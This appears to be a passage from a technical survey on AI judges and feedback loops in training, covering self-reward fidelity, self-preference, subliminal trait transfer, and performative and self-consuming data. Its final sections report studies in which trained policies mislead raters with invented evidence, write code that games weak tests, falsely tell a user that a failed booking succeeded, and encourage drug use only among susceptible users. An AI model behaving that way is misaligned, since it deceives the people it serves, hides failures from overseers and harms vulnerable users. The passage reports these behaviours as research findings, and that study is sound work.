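Freezing a copy of the judge stops training from rewriting it, but the copy still goes stale, as any frozen judge does. Chen and Pan tracked how closely the frozen judge's ranking of the policy's latest images matched that of an outside panel of three learned judges of human preference (HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward). The rank correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.18 over training. The frozen judge stayed just as accurate on the fixed test, so the policy had moved to images that the judge ranks badly. Optimisation may explain some of the fall, because it can make the images' self-scores so similar that small errors decide their order.

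Retraining the judge on new outputs is the usual remedy for staleness, but a self-rewarding system has only its own labels to retrain on. Chen and Pan tested this over five consecutive training runs. Between runs, they updated the judge on its own labels for the latest images, then froze it again. The judge's agreement with the panel recovered after each update and then decayed. Its median peak over three seeds fell from 0.50 after the first update to 0.19 after the fourth. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, a gold model labelled the new outputs instead, and later judges improved.

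### How reliable the self-judge has to be

Zhu and colleagues measure a self-judge's reliability by its *self-reward fidelity*, its average agreement with an outside evaluator on answers from the current policy:

$$\text{fidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[1-|o(x,y)-r_\theta(x,y)|\right]$$

Here $o$ is the outside evaluator's score and $r_\theta$ is the model's own, both between 0 and 1. With yes-or-no verdicts, fidelity is the share of answers on which the two agree. GPT-5 was the outside evaluator, and the gold score was the share of answers it judged good.

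To find out how much fidelity the loop needs, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on a safety task and deliberately changed some of its verdicts. The model started with 89.9% good answers and a fidelity of 84.8%. Left alone, it gained 2.3 points over three rounds. Reversing some correct verdicts at random lowered the starting fidelity:

| Starting fidelity | Change in good answers after three rounds (points) |
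|---|---|
| 84.8% (unaltered) | +2.3 |
| 80.6% | +0.3 |
| 76.3% | −6.1 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 |

Zhu and colleagues call the range where improvement turns into decline a phase-transition region, and stress that it depends on the model and the task. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the turning point was a fidelity of about 75% to 77%, within the larger model's range. The smaller model's unaltered fidelity was only 71.8%, so it declined even without added errors.

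The judge does a surprising amount of harm for one that is right 72% of the time. Suppose it errs equally often on good and bad answers and receives one of each. It ranks them correctly when both verdicts are right, which happens 52% of the time (0.72²), and backwards when both are wrong, which happens 8% of the time (0.28²). Otherwise it gives both answers the same verdict, and they don't form a pair. Correct pairs therefore outnumber reversed ones by more than six to one.

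A control with a frozen judge suggests that the corrupted labels did most of their damage by changing the judge that produced the next round's labels. The frozen and moving versions shared the same first update. After that, at a starting fidelity of 72.1%, the share of good answers fell by another 12.8 points with the moving judge and 0.1 with the frozen one. The first update accounted for only about half a point of the moving judge's total fall of 13.3 points. At a starting fidelity of 17.0%, the losses after the first update were 48.8 points with the moving judge and 6.0 with the frozen one.

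Zhu and colleagues explain this with the same first-order argument as above. If an update that improves the answers also points in a direction that improves the judge, both roles benefit. If bad labels turn the update against that direction, a small enough step is certain to make the judge worse. Their proof covers only a single step, so it doesn't show that the judge keeps getting worse.

They also altered the training prompts to make the self-judge's verdicts less reliable, while keeping the recipe the same. All four of their models did worse on the safety task than with ordinary prompts. A developer who collects prompts from outside sources could therefore harm a self-rewarding model without changing its labels.

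In these language experiments, using a frozen judge caused almost no loss at moderate fidelity, but in the image experiment it still led to a 7.6-point loss. The training schedules may explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues' policies produced new answers for judging only three times, while Chen and Pan's did so at each of 2,000 steps and had far more opportunity to find the judge's errors.

A third comparison found little difference between frozen and moving self-judges. In *What Is Missing*, Stranges and Yang (2026) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct describe what each of its answers lacked, then calculated a score from the similarity in meaning between the answer and the description. GPT-4o mini compared the trained models' answers to 1,000 prompts with those of the original model. The model trained with a frozen judge won 52.0% of the time, and the one trained with a moving judge won 51.3%. The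 standard error of each figure is about 1.6 points, and training on random scores gave 49.9%, so the test can't show that either version helped or which was better. Training loss fell further with the frozen judge, but that only shows that the policy fitted the judge's choices more closely.

### When self-judging works

Self-judging has also produced gains. On ordinary prompts, three of Zhu and colleagues' four models improved on the safety task. Qwen-3-4B also improved on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions across many subjects, even though its training used no outside labels.

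| Model and task | Good answers, before → after | Fidelity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 62.4% → 69.6% | 89.4% → 91.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 89.9% → 92.2% | 84.8% → 91.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety | 88.6% → 45.4% | 71.8% → 44.4% |

High fidelity doesn't always mean that the judge can tell good answers from bad. In terms of the policy's accuracy $a$ and the judge's true- and false-positive rates,

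$$\text{fidelity}=a\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-a)(1-\mathrm{FPR})$$

A judge that accepts everything has both rates equal to 1, so its fidelity equals $a$. Llama-3.1-8B's final fidelity of 91.1% is slightly below the 92.2% that such a judge would have. The increase from 84.8% may therefore mean that the judge became more lenient towards a policy whose answers were mostly good.

The Qwen result on MMLU-Pro is more convincing. The judge reached a fidelity of 91.0%, whereas accepting every answer would have given 69.6%, so the model could recognise many of its own wrong answers. Self-rewarding training ought to work when a model can do this.

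The same formula suggests how Llama-3.1-8B's judging failed when the model collapsed in one stress test. After six rounds, only 25.6% of its answers were good, and its fidelity, or agreement with GPT-5, was 27.8%. Rejecting every answer would have given about 74% agreement, so the model must have been accepting most of the bad ones.

### Locking the judge

The simplest repair is to stop the judge from changing while the policy trains. Chen and Pan compared four ways of supplying the judge's weights. They measured rewriting by the judge's loss of AUC on the fixed test. They measured overall damage by the change in the outside panel's score, in standard deviations of the original model's scores.

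| Judge's weights | Loss of AUC | Change in panel score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared throughout | 0.18 | −1.19 |
| Slow-moving average of the shared weights | 0.12 | −0.83 |
| Shared for 250 steps, then locked | 0.056 | −0.54 |
| Frozen from the start | 0 | −0.58 |

Locking the judge roughly halved the damage. The remaining damage comes from exploitation, which no choice of weights in the table prevents. Chen and Pan prefer to lock the judge after 250 steps so that it can follow the policy's early changes. The results don't show much benefit from the delay, since the last two rows are nearly equal and their ranges across seeds overlap.

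The experiments also included a KL penalty at seven strengths. Weak penalties left most of the damage in place, and strong ones prevented the policy from learning. This fits the finding that the exploited images were typical of the original model, because a policy can favour such images without moving far from that model. But every run with the penalty used a shared judge, so these runs don't show how well a penalty would work with a locked one.

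### Adding a few outside scores

To deal with the remaining exploitation, Chen and Pan replaced the self-judge's score with the outside panel's on a small share of images, which they call anchors. Anchoring one image in 16 reduced the drop in panel score from 0.54 to 0.03 when the judge was locked. With a shared judge, the score still fell by 0.59, so anchoring at that rate couldn't make up for the rewriting of the judge.

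| Source of the reward | Images scored from outside | GenEval | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 49.5 | – |
| Locked self-judge | None | 44.9 | 2.5 |
| Locked self-judge with anchors | 1 in 16 | 54.4 | 2.6 |
| Outside panel alone | All | 51.5 | 7.4 |
| Separate 7-billion-parameter judge | All | 56.0 | 10.4 |
| Full method | About 1 in 16 | 60.2 | 2.9 |

More outside scoring wasn't always better. Having the panel score every image raised the panel's score by 1.39, compared with 0.12 when it scored one in 16, but gave a lower GenEval score. The panel is made up of learned judges, and a policy trained only on their scores can exploit them too.

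The full method makes two further changes. First, the self-judge scores each latent at four levels of added noise, so an image has to match its prompt at all four to score well. Second, the system runs the shared judge alongside the locked copy and compares their scores. When the scores have diverged, it requests outside scores for the images that the shared judge rates highest relative to the locked copy. It also uses these outside scores to correct the self-scores of the other images in the group.

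Raters found this method's images more faithful to the prompt than those from the policy trained with the separate judge in 61% of judgments, excluding ties. The results were similar on a second generator, Show-o2, whose GenEval score fell from 73.0 to 69.4 with a locked self-judge alone and rose to 79.2 with the full method. Both generators are small, with about 1.5 and 3.9 billion parameters. The comparison with the separate judge also doesn't isolate the effect of self-judging, because only the full method uses the three panel judges.

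### Separating the two kinds of update

Zhu and colleagues leave the judge free to change but limit how much the policy's training can change it. They take 16 questions with answers from the original model and calculate, for each, the direction in the weights that would most alter the judge's verdict. During training they remove part of every update that lies in the space spanned by those 16 directions:

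$$\Delta\theta'=\Delta\theta-\alpha\,QQ^{\top}\Delta\theta$$

The matrix $Q$ describes that space, and α is the fraction removed. The removal acts directly on the product $\nabla_\theta r_\theta\cdot\Delta\theta$ that causes rewriting. With α = 0.5, the usual setting, each of the 16 verdict scores changes about half as much as it otherwise would. The calculation needs no outside labels and adds about 2% to training time.

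They compared this with ordinary self-rewarding training and with a frozen judge, using Llama-3.1-8B on the safety task. At the start, 89.9% of the model's answers were good.

| | Ordinary prompts | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Moving judge | 92.2% | 74.5% |
| Moving judge with limited updates | 91.9% | 85.2% |
| Frozen judge | 91.5% | 87.7% |

The frozen judge was the most robust here and lowered the score on ordinary prompts by less than a point. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the limited updates did better than the frozen judge under the same stress test, 81.7% to 79.4%. These figures come from single runs, and Zhu and colleagues don't claim the differences are statistically significant.

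Part of the benefit comes from taking smaller steps. Shortening the ordinary updates to the same length without changing their direction raised the stress-test result from 74.5% to 79.4%, nearly half of the full improvement. The method also removes changes to the judge whether they are beneficial or harmful. On ordinary prompts, 45% of what it removed was beneficial and 40% was harmful, while under the stress test 76% was harmful. Limiting updates therefore makes most sense when training is already damaging the judge. For example, the small Llama-3.2-3B started with 88.6% good answers on ordinary prompts and finished with 84.4% when updates were limited, compared with 45.4% when they weren't.

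A developer can check for such damage with only a few outside labels. With 32 labeled answers, estimates of fidelity averaged 90.5% for Llama-3.1-8B after ordinary training and 73.3% after the stress test, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 points. If most of the policy's answers are good, the developer also needs to check how the judge handles the bad ones, because a judge that approves everything would pass the same test.

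## Traits a judge passes on through its scores

Training the policy can't change a judge that has its own weights. But the judge may still come from the same pretrained model as the policy, as in several early RLHF experiments, or have learned from the same model's outputs. Such a judge may overrate text that resembles its own, and its scores may reflect preferences unrelated to quality.

### Self-preference

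*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to choose its own answers over those of other models or people. The judge's answers may be better, so this tendency isn't a bias in itself. Researchers need an independent measure of quality to tell bias from good judgment.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) measured self-preference using multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model picked an option and explained its choice, then each judge compared pairs of answers in which exactly one was right. Self-preference is harmful only when the judge's own answer is wrong. The judges saw every pair in both orders, and Mahbub and Feng discarded verdicts that changed with the order. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answer to another model's 73% of the time, but its answer was the right one only 66% of the time. Weaker models underrated their own answers.

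Part of the bias depends on the judge recognising its own answers. In the harmful cases, judges were much more likely to choose answers they had identified as their own in a separate test (a correlation of 0.63). Mahbub and Feng therefore replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Accuracy on the harmful cases rose for all the original judges, and by 3 to 7 percentage points for four others tested later. The same edits had much less effect when a judge compared two other models' answers, and human raters found no difference in quality, so the edits seem to have worked mainly by hiding authorship.

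A more thorough disguise instead increased harmful self-preference. The judge first paraphrased its rival's answer, so that both answers were in its own style. With no difference in style left, it chose the answer it agreed with. Disguise can't fix this, because the judge had already picked the wrong option when it answered the question itself. Low accuracy on the harmful cases is also not entirely favouritism. These cases include only questions the judge got wrong, so a judge that simply kept to its earlier beliefs would fail them too.

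When there is no answer key, people's choices can serve as the standard. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages and tested whether judges favoured responses from their own model or family more than human annotators and unrelated judges did on the same pairs. In nine of 12 combinations of a judge and a related model, the judge did so, by 5 to 11 percentage points. The effect was largest for overall quality and naturalness, the most subjective criteria.

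However, judges did not reliably favour responses from their own model family. GPT-4o mini favoured its own responses by 10 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own. Only one person annotated each pair, and a second reviewed the choice, so some of the measured bias may reflect the annotator's taste.

### Preference leakage

A policy can also come to resemble its judge through its training data. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a Llama model on answers written by a GPT model, then uses that GPT model as the judge. The policy has learned to write like its judge, even though the two models come from different companies.

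*Preference Leakage* (2025) gives this problem its name. It distinguishes three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the training data: they are the same model, one inherits from the other, or they belong to the same family. In experiments across several judges and benchmarks, the judges favoured models trained on data from a model related to them in one of these ways. The paper describes this bias as harder to detect than those already known. A developer who wants an independent judge therefore has to know where the policy's fine-tuning data came from as well as which model the policy started from.

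The judge's bias has no effect on training under GRPO if it raises the score of everything the policy writes equally, but if it raises scores more for the outputs most like the judge's own, training makes those outputs more common.

### Number lists and favourite animals

A judge's scores may reflect a preference that no reader would notice in the outputs. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned on number sequences from another model can acquire that model's traits, such as a favourite animal, although the sequences never mention animals. They called this *subliminal learning*.

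Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether a judge's choices alone could have this effect. The policy and the judge were separate copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The policy, with no animal in its prompt, wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge's prompt told it that it loved cats, for example, and the team calculated how much this prompt changed the probability that the judge gave to each list:

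$$\Delta s(y)=\log p_{\text{judge}}(y\mid\text{cat prompt})-\log p_{\text{judge}}(y\mid\text{neutral prompt})$$

The list with the highest value became the preferred response, and the one with the lowest became the rejected response. The team trained one policy on these labels and another on the same labels reversed. They then asked both policies to choose a favourite from five animals, using 50 versions of the question. The table shows the share of questions on which the policy trained on the judge's labels gave the target animal a higher probability than the other policy did. With no effect, the share would be about 50%.

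| Source of the labels | Training | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's probabilities | DPO | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| Judge's probabilities | Fine-tuning on the preferred lists | 70% | 96% | 84% |
| Judge's stated choice | DPO | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| Stated choice of a judge already trained to favour the animal | DPO | 2% | 84% | 62% |

Labels taken from the judge's probabilities clearly carried a preference for cats and lions. When the judge instead had to name the list that best matched its "inner preferences", the results were inconsistent, and for cats they went in the wrong direction.

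Magistrali and colleagues also repeated the process, with the trained policy writing new lists for the judge to label. The gap between the two policies grew for all three animals with ordinary fine-tuning but shrank for all three with DPO, so repeated rounds don't always strengthen the trait.

Subtracting the neutral probability makes the trait much easier to pass on. Most of what makes a number list probable, such as correct formatting, is the same under both prompts, so the subtraction removes it and leaves labels that depend only on the animal prompt. A developer training for quality would have no reason to subtract the neutral probability.

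### Transfer through ordinary scores

Kim and Choi (2026) left out the subtraction in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. Their policies, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was a copy of the policy's starting model, given a favourite animal by a prompt or by fine-tuning. Each list's score was the full log-probability the judge gave it, and the policies trained on these scores for 80 steps using GRPO with a KL penalty. In this design, what all the judges have in common accounts for 96% to 99.6% of their effect.

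To detect the small remainder, Kim and Choi trained policies in pairs. Both policies in a pair had the same starting weights and prompts, but one judge favoured elephants, for example, and the other favoured tigers. Let $B$ be the average log-probability a policy gives to "elephant" minus the average it gives to "tiger", in sentences about its favourite animal. Transfer is half the difference between the two policies' changes in $B$:

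$$S=\tfrac12\left(\Delta B_{\text{elephant judge}}-\Delta B_{\text{tiger judge}}\right)$$

The experiment had 48 cells, one for each combination of two policies, two ways of giving the judge its animal, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Kim and Choi excluded two cells because the starting policy wrote too few valid lists. They found transfer in 17 of the remaining 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning that about one in 20 such findings should be false. They also count an eighteenth, at 5.6%. All 18 moved in the judge's direction, and 10 remained under a stricter correction.

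The effects were small. At a typical $S$ of 0.035, the ratio of the two names' probabilities differs between the policies by a factor of $e^{0.07}$, or about 1.07. If one policy assigned the two names equal probability, the other would assign them about 51.7% and 48.3%.

Hidden references to animals don't explain the results. None of the 2.6 million recorded number lists contained an animal's name. In one cell with invented words, the policy did write words such as "squishy" and "slithery" while training against a judge that favoured slugs, but the other 17 findings held without that cell.

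### What happens in one update

The judges' shared preferences are far larger than the trait, yet the trait still gets through. A calculation for a single training step shows how. Let $A(y_i)$ be the GRPO advantage of output $y_i$, and $k(y_i)$ how much $B$ rises when training makes that output slightly more likely. With a small learning rate $\eta$, one step changes $B$ by about

$$\Delta B\approx\eta\sum_i A(y_i)\,k(y_i)$$

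At the first step, both policies in a pair have the same weights, so $k$ is the same for both. The difference between them therefore comes only from their judges:

$$\Delta S\approx\eta\sum_i d(y_i)\,k(y_i),\qquad d=\frac{A_{\text{elephant}}-A_{\text{tiger}}}{2}$$

Preferences that the judges share largely cancel in $d$, however large they are. Since $d$ averages zero within each group, the sum is proportional to the covariance of $d$ and $k$. It is positive when the outputs that the elephant judge scores relatively highly tend to be the ones that move the policy towards "elephant".

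Suppose $d$ is 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 for four lists. If their values of $k$ are 2, 1, −1 and −2, the products $dk$ sum to 0.6 and the trait starts to transfer. If the values are 2, −2, 1 and −1, the products sum to zero. The judges disagree just as much in the second case, but their disagreement has no effect on this preference.

Kim and Choi divide the route from the judge to the policy's answers into four stages, and a trait can be lost at any of them.

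*Emission* means that the judge's animal affects its scores. This happened in 45 of the 46 cells. With invented words, judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, each animal prompt made the judge favour either larger or smaller ones. Changing "You love elephants" to "You hate elephants" left most of the number preferences in place, so they seem to come largely from the animal's name being in the prompt rather than from any liking for the animal.

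*Absorption* is the correlation between $d$ and $k$, which measures whether the favoured outputs move the policy's own preference. It helped predict which pairs of animals would transfer when the judge's preference came from a prompt, but not reliably. The cell with the highest absorption showed no detectable transfer.

*Transfer* is the change in $B$ that builds up over training. The first-step calculation becomes less accurate as the policy changes, because the same list can later have a different effect on $B$. In some cells the alignment between judge and policy formed only during training, and in others it reversed.

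*Behaviour* is the effect on the policy's answers. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 cells and found a shift in two, but neither shift remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. A policy can give a name a slightly higher probability in a fixed sentence without choosing it more often in its answers.

They also trained both policies on the average of the two judges' scores, which removed the difference between the judges. In the two cells they tested, transfer disappeared, although the policies moved about as far from their starting point as before. This is expected, since policies trained on the same reward have no reason to differ systematically, but it rules out the pairing method itself as the source of the effect.

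Kim and Choi used the same design with less harmless traits, prompting judges to love being rude, harsh or persuasive and then having them score invented words and numbers. At the end of training, six of 12 cells showed a reliable shift, four towards the judge's trait and two away from it. In one of the four, a judge that favoured harshness made the Qwen policy more likely to describe itself as harsh. The effect on the policies' implied choices was at most one percentage point.

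### Does a judge from another family help?

Kim and Choi repeated the experiments with the judges swapped, so that Qwen scored Llama's lists and Llama scored Qwen's. The judges' animals still affected their scores in 45 of 46 cells, but the judges favoured different lists from those the policy's own starting model had favoured. No cell showed reliable transfer. With only eight pairs of policies per cell, these tests could have missed small effects, but average transfer across all the cells fell from 0.016 to 0.002, with an interval that includes zero.

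Kim and Choi also trained policies in eight cells against 8-billion-parameter judges from both families, and found no reliable transfer even when the judge came from the policy's own family. They then fine-tuned copies of the policy's starting model on comparisons that named both animals in the same words and reversed only the preference. These judges had clearly learned the preference, but in the three cells tested, it didn't transfer as before. Transfer seems to depend on whether the judge's incidental preferences happen to favor outputs that shift this particular policy, which is most likely when the judge is a near copy of the policy's starting model.

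This is a reason for developers to avoid using such copies as judges, or at least to test the policy for traits that the judge's prompt or fine-tuning might have introduced. The KL penalty didn't prevent transfer, and in two cells neither did replacing the scores with their ranks. Kim and Choi suggest measuring emission and absorption before training. These measurements correctly flagged the three cells in the rude, harsh and persuasive experiments where nothing transferred. In the animal experiments, though, predictions based on absorption were right 57% of the time, while always predicting no reliable transfer would have been right 61% of the time.

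The results are weaker evidence about judges that rate real answers for quality, because the policies were small, the text had no meaning, and the scores that passed on traits were the probabilities the judge assigned to whole outputs. Neither study tested an ordinary RLHF reward model.

A judge from another family may also be no better at judging. In Mikhailov and colleagues' benchmark, judges from the same family agreed with one another barely more than judges from different families did (0.30 against 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In Zhou's mathematics experiment, judges from different developers accepted the same plausible errors. Changing families makes this kind of transfer less likely, but a developer still has to check the new judge against known answers or human judgments.

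## Loops through users and training data

Once a developer releases a policy, users' reactions to its outputs can end up in later training data. Users rate answers, discard some outputs and post others online, where a developer may collect them to train the next generator. Using the policy may also change what people ask for and what they like. This loop is slower than deliberate rounds of relabelling, and it can run without anyone planning it.

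### Stable predictions and good predictions

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative*, because acting on them changes the outcomes they are about. They write $D(\theta)$ for the data that appear once people act on a model with parameters θ. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss $\ell$ on those data:

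$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

A performatively optimal model has the lowest such risk. A performatively stable model $\theta_S$, like the stable judge in Wolf and colleagues' account of iterated RLHF, is one that retraining leaves unchanged:

$$\theta_S=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_S)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

Another model might still have a lower risk on the different data that it would have produced.

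An example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers filled in, shows the difference. Suppose a model predicts default rates of 0.5 + θ and 0.5 − θ for two equally sized groups of borrowers. The predictions affect the true rates, which are 0.6 + 0.3θ for the first group and 0.4 − 0.3θ for the second. If the model starts by predicting 50% for the first group, repeated retraining changes that prediction to 60%, then 63%, then 63.9%, until it settles at 64.3%.

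| Model | Predicted rate, first group | Actual rate, first group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 75.0% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The optimal model overstates the first group's risk. This pushes the two groups' outcomes further apart, which makes them easier to predict, and the gain in predictability outweighs the error in the stated rates. The optimal model also causes more defaults in the first group than the stable model does. Stable models are therefore not always optimal, and choosing the optimal one may be bad for the people it affects.

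Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond only weakly to changes in the model and the loss is smooth and curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Under similar conditions, every stable model is close to every optimal one. If the conditions for convergence don't hold, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so the retrained model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The loss of a large neural network doesn't have the required shape, which is another reason the theorem gives no guarantee for RLHF.

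For a judge, $D(\theta)$ is the set of choices people make after using a policy trained against that judge. Suppose a policy flatters its users until they expect praise and rate answers accordingly. A developer who refits the judge to their ratings may get the same judge back. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable model as one whose optimality nobody can refute with the data it induces. The ratings would confirm the judge, but they couldn't show whether people would have preferred blunter answers had they never got used to praise.

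### Retraining on chosen outputs

Users can also steer the next generator without a judge or a reward. Suppose a generator writes in style A half the time and style B the other half. Users see two random outputs and keep one. When the styles differ, they keep A 60% of the time. The next generator trains only on the outputs users kept.

If A's share is $p$, both outputs are in style A with probability $p^2$, and the styles differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. A's share in the next round is therefore

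$$p'=p^2+0.6\times 2p(1-p)=p+0.2\,p(1-p)$$

A's share rises from 50% to 55% after one round, then to about 60% and 65%. It reaches 89% after ten rounds and 99% after twenty, and it tends to 100% even though users still prefer B in 40% of the comparisons between the two styles.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general case. Its motivating example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for a prompt and lets the user pick one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public dataset, includes only the enlarged pictures. In the paper's model, a user chooses among $K$ outputs, picking each with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the user's hidden score for that output. With two outputs this is the Bradley–Terry model, and a 60% preference for one output means its score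 is 0.41 higher.

They assume that scores have an upper limit and that each new generator exactly reproduces the distribution of the chosen outputs. The average of $e^r$ then rises every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of $e^r$, until the average reaches its maximum and the variance vanishes. If the first generator gives positive probability to outputs with the highest score, only those outputs remain in the limit, in their original proportions.

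When $K$ is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by $e^r$ and rescales the result. After $t$ rounds, the distribution is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with β = 1/t. Ten rounds of ordinary choices are therefore equivalent to RLHF with β = 0.1, and every further round weakens this implicit penalty. Choosing between only two outputs slows the process. In the example, ten rounds make A about 8 times as common as B, compared with 58 times in the large-$K$ limit.

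Mixing in original data changes the result. If a share $w$ of each round's training data comes from the first generator, which used both styles equally, the formula becomes

$$p'=0.5\,w+(1-w)\left[p+0.2\,p(1-p)\right]$$

| Original data in each round | A's share after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 89% | 100% |
| 1% | 64% | 87% | 98% |
| 10% | 62% | 75% | 79% |
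| 50% | 54% | 55% | 55% |

With any fixed share of original data, B survives, but a small share preserves very little of it.

Ferbach and colleagues prove two results for such mixtures. The average of $e^r$ stays above its original value, so the original data limit the drift but don't cancel it. The KL divergence from the original distribution also stays below a fixed bound if users choose from $K$ outputs and the chosen ones make up less than $1/K$ of the training data. With four outputs to choose from, that is less than a quarter. If users choose between two outputs and their choices make up a third of the data, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The condition is stricter than the example requires, since A's share settles at 79% even when chosen outputs make up 90% of the data.

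They also retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. When the simulated choices favoured pictures that a classifier recognised as planes, planes dominated the output within ten rounds. In another run, the choices favoured pictures that the classifier was confident about, whatever the class. The class shares still became steadily more unequal, because it is more confident about some classes than others. When two-thirds of the training data were real pictures, the shares stayed roughly equal and the average score rose before levelling off.

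Original data give less protection when some people choose maliciously. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeats the CIFAR-10 experiment with choices designed to mislead the model. Adding real pictures moved the outputs back towards the real distribution, but a limited number of them did not defend against the attack.

This theory treats users' tastes as fixed. If seeing more of style A makes people like it more, the 60% preference also rises, and A takes over sooner.

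### When changing the users improves the score

A news recommender that predicts clicks can improve its score by learning what its readers like. It can also do so by driving away readers who are hard to predict, or by narrowing the interests of those who stay. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study this second approach, in which a system changes the distribution of its own inputs. They call an incentive to do so *hidden* if the training method doesn't lead the system to act on it. For example, a system that learns only from its immediate error gets no credit for making future readers more predictable.

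They used a simple game to test whether such incentives stay hidden. In each round, an agent either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 points in that round and raises its reward by 1 point in the next, which represents giving up some reward now for easier inputs later. An agent that learns only from immediate reward should defect, and with an ordinary training algorithm it nearly always did.

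The team then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring ones. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each one still learned only from its immediate reward. The outer loop copied agents that had cooperated in the previous round because they had higher scores.

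The outer loop had a similar effect in a simulated news service, where readers grew more interested in whatever topic they saw and used the service less if the top article didn't interest them. The recommenders became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. To remove the incentive, Krueger and colleagues rotated the systems between copies of the environment so that none of them benefited from its own changes. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

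The recommender was a very small network, and the simulation was built so that recommendations changed readers. The experiment therefore shows only that an outer loop can increase that change. A company that tries several policies on its users for weeks and keeps the one with the best ratings runs a similar outer loop. It could select a policy that changes its users, even if no individual training run rewards changing them.

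### Persuading raters

A policy can also learn to write outputs that make the people who supply labels or test it less accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this with two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. They used PPO to train the first against reward models learned from human judgments. They rewarded the second when its programs passed their two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that human evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests.

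The team then paid 35 people to check the answers and ten students to check the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program. They approved the trained models' outputs more often, but those outputs were hardly more likely to be correct.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
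| Questions, judge trained on similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, judge trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the original model's, so carelessness doesn't explain why they missed the faults.

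These figures are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

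The reported bugs concern how the models were trained. Those models' outputs may still have fooled people more easily, but the study is no longer good evidence that a standard RLHF run would produce such models, or that the effect would be this large.

### Finding the users who can be persuaded

Paid raters are usually anonymous to the policy, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. A policy talking with a user, however, has information about that person. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training on users' ratings would lead a policy to treat susceptible users differently.

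The researchers used language models to simulate users and their feedback. In each round, the current policy talked to these users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations that received especially good or bad ratings. The main policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage drug use in therapy-style chats when the user wanted approval for it. It also learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because the user couldn't see the error and rated honest reports badly.

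In those first experiments, every user rewarded such behaviour. The team then made only some of the therapy users susceptible and gave them background details suggesting, for instance, that they depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to give them harmful encouragement and to give the rest appropriate advice. It also did so when the details didn't state that a user was gullible.

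A simple calculation shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose harmful encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by 1 point and lowers anyone else's by 1 point. The policy's average rating falls by 0.96 if it encourages everyone, but rises by 0.02 if it encourages only the susceptible 2%. The gain is small, but once the policy can tell the two groups apart, it can encourage the susceptible users without lowering anyone's rating.

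Targeting also makes the harm harder to find. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the policy trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model. These tests don't contain the user details that trigger the behaviour. Developers would be more likely to find it by examining conversations from the training distribution, although the team's language-model judges often missed the subtler cases.

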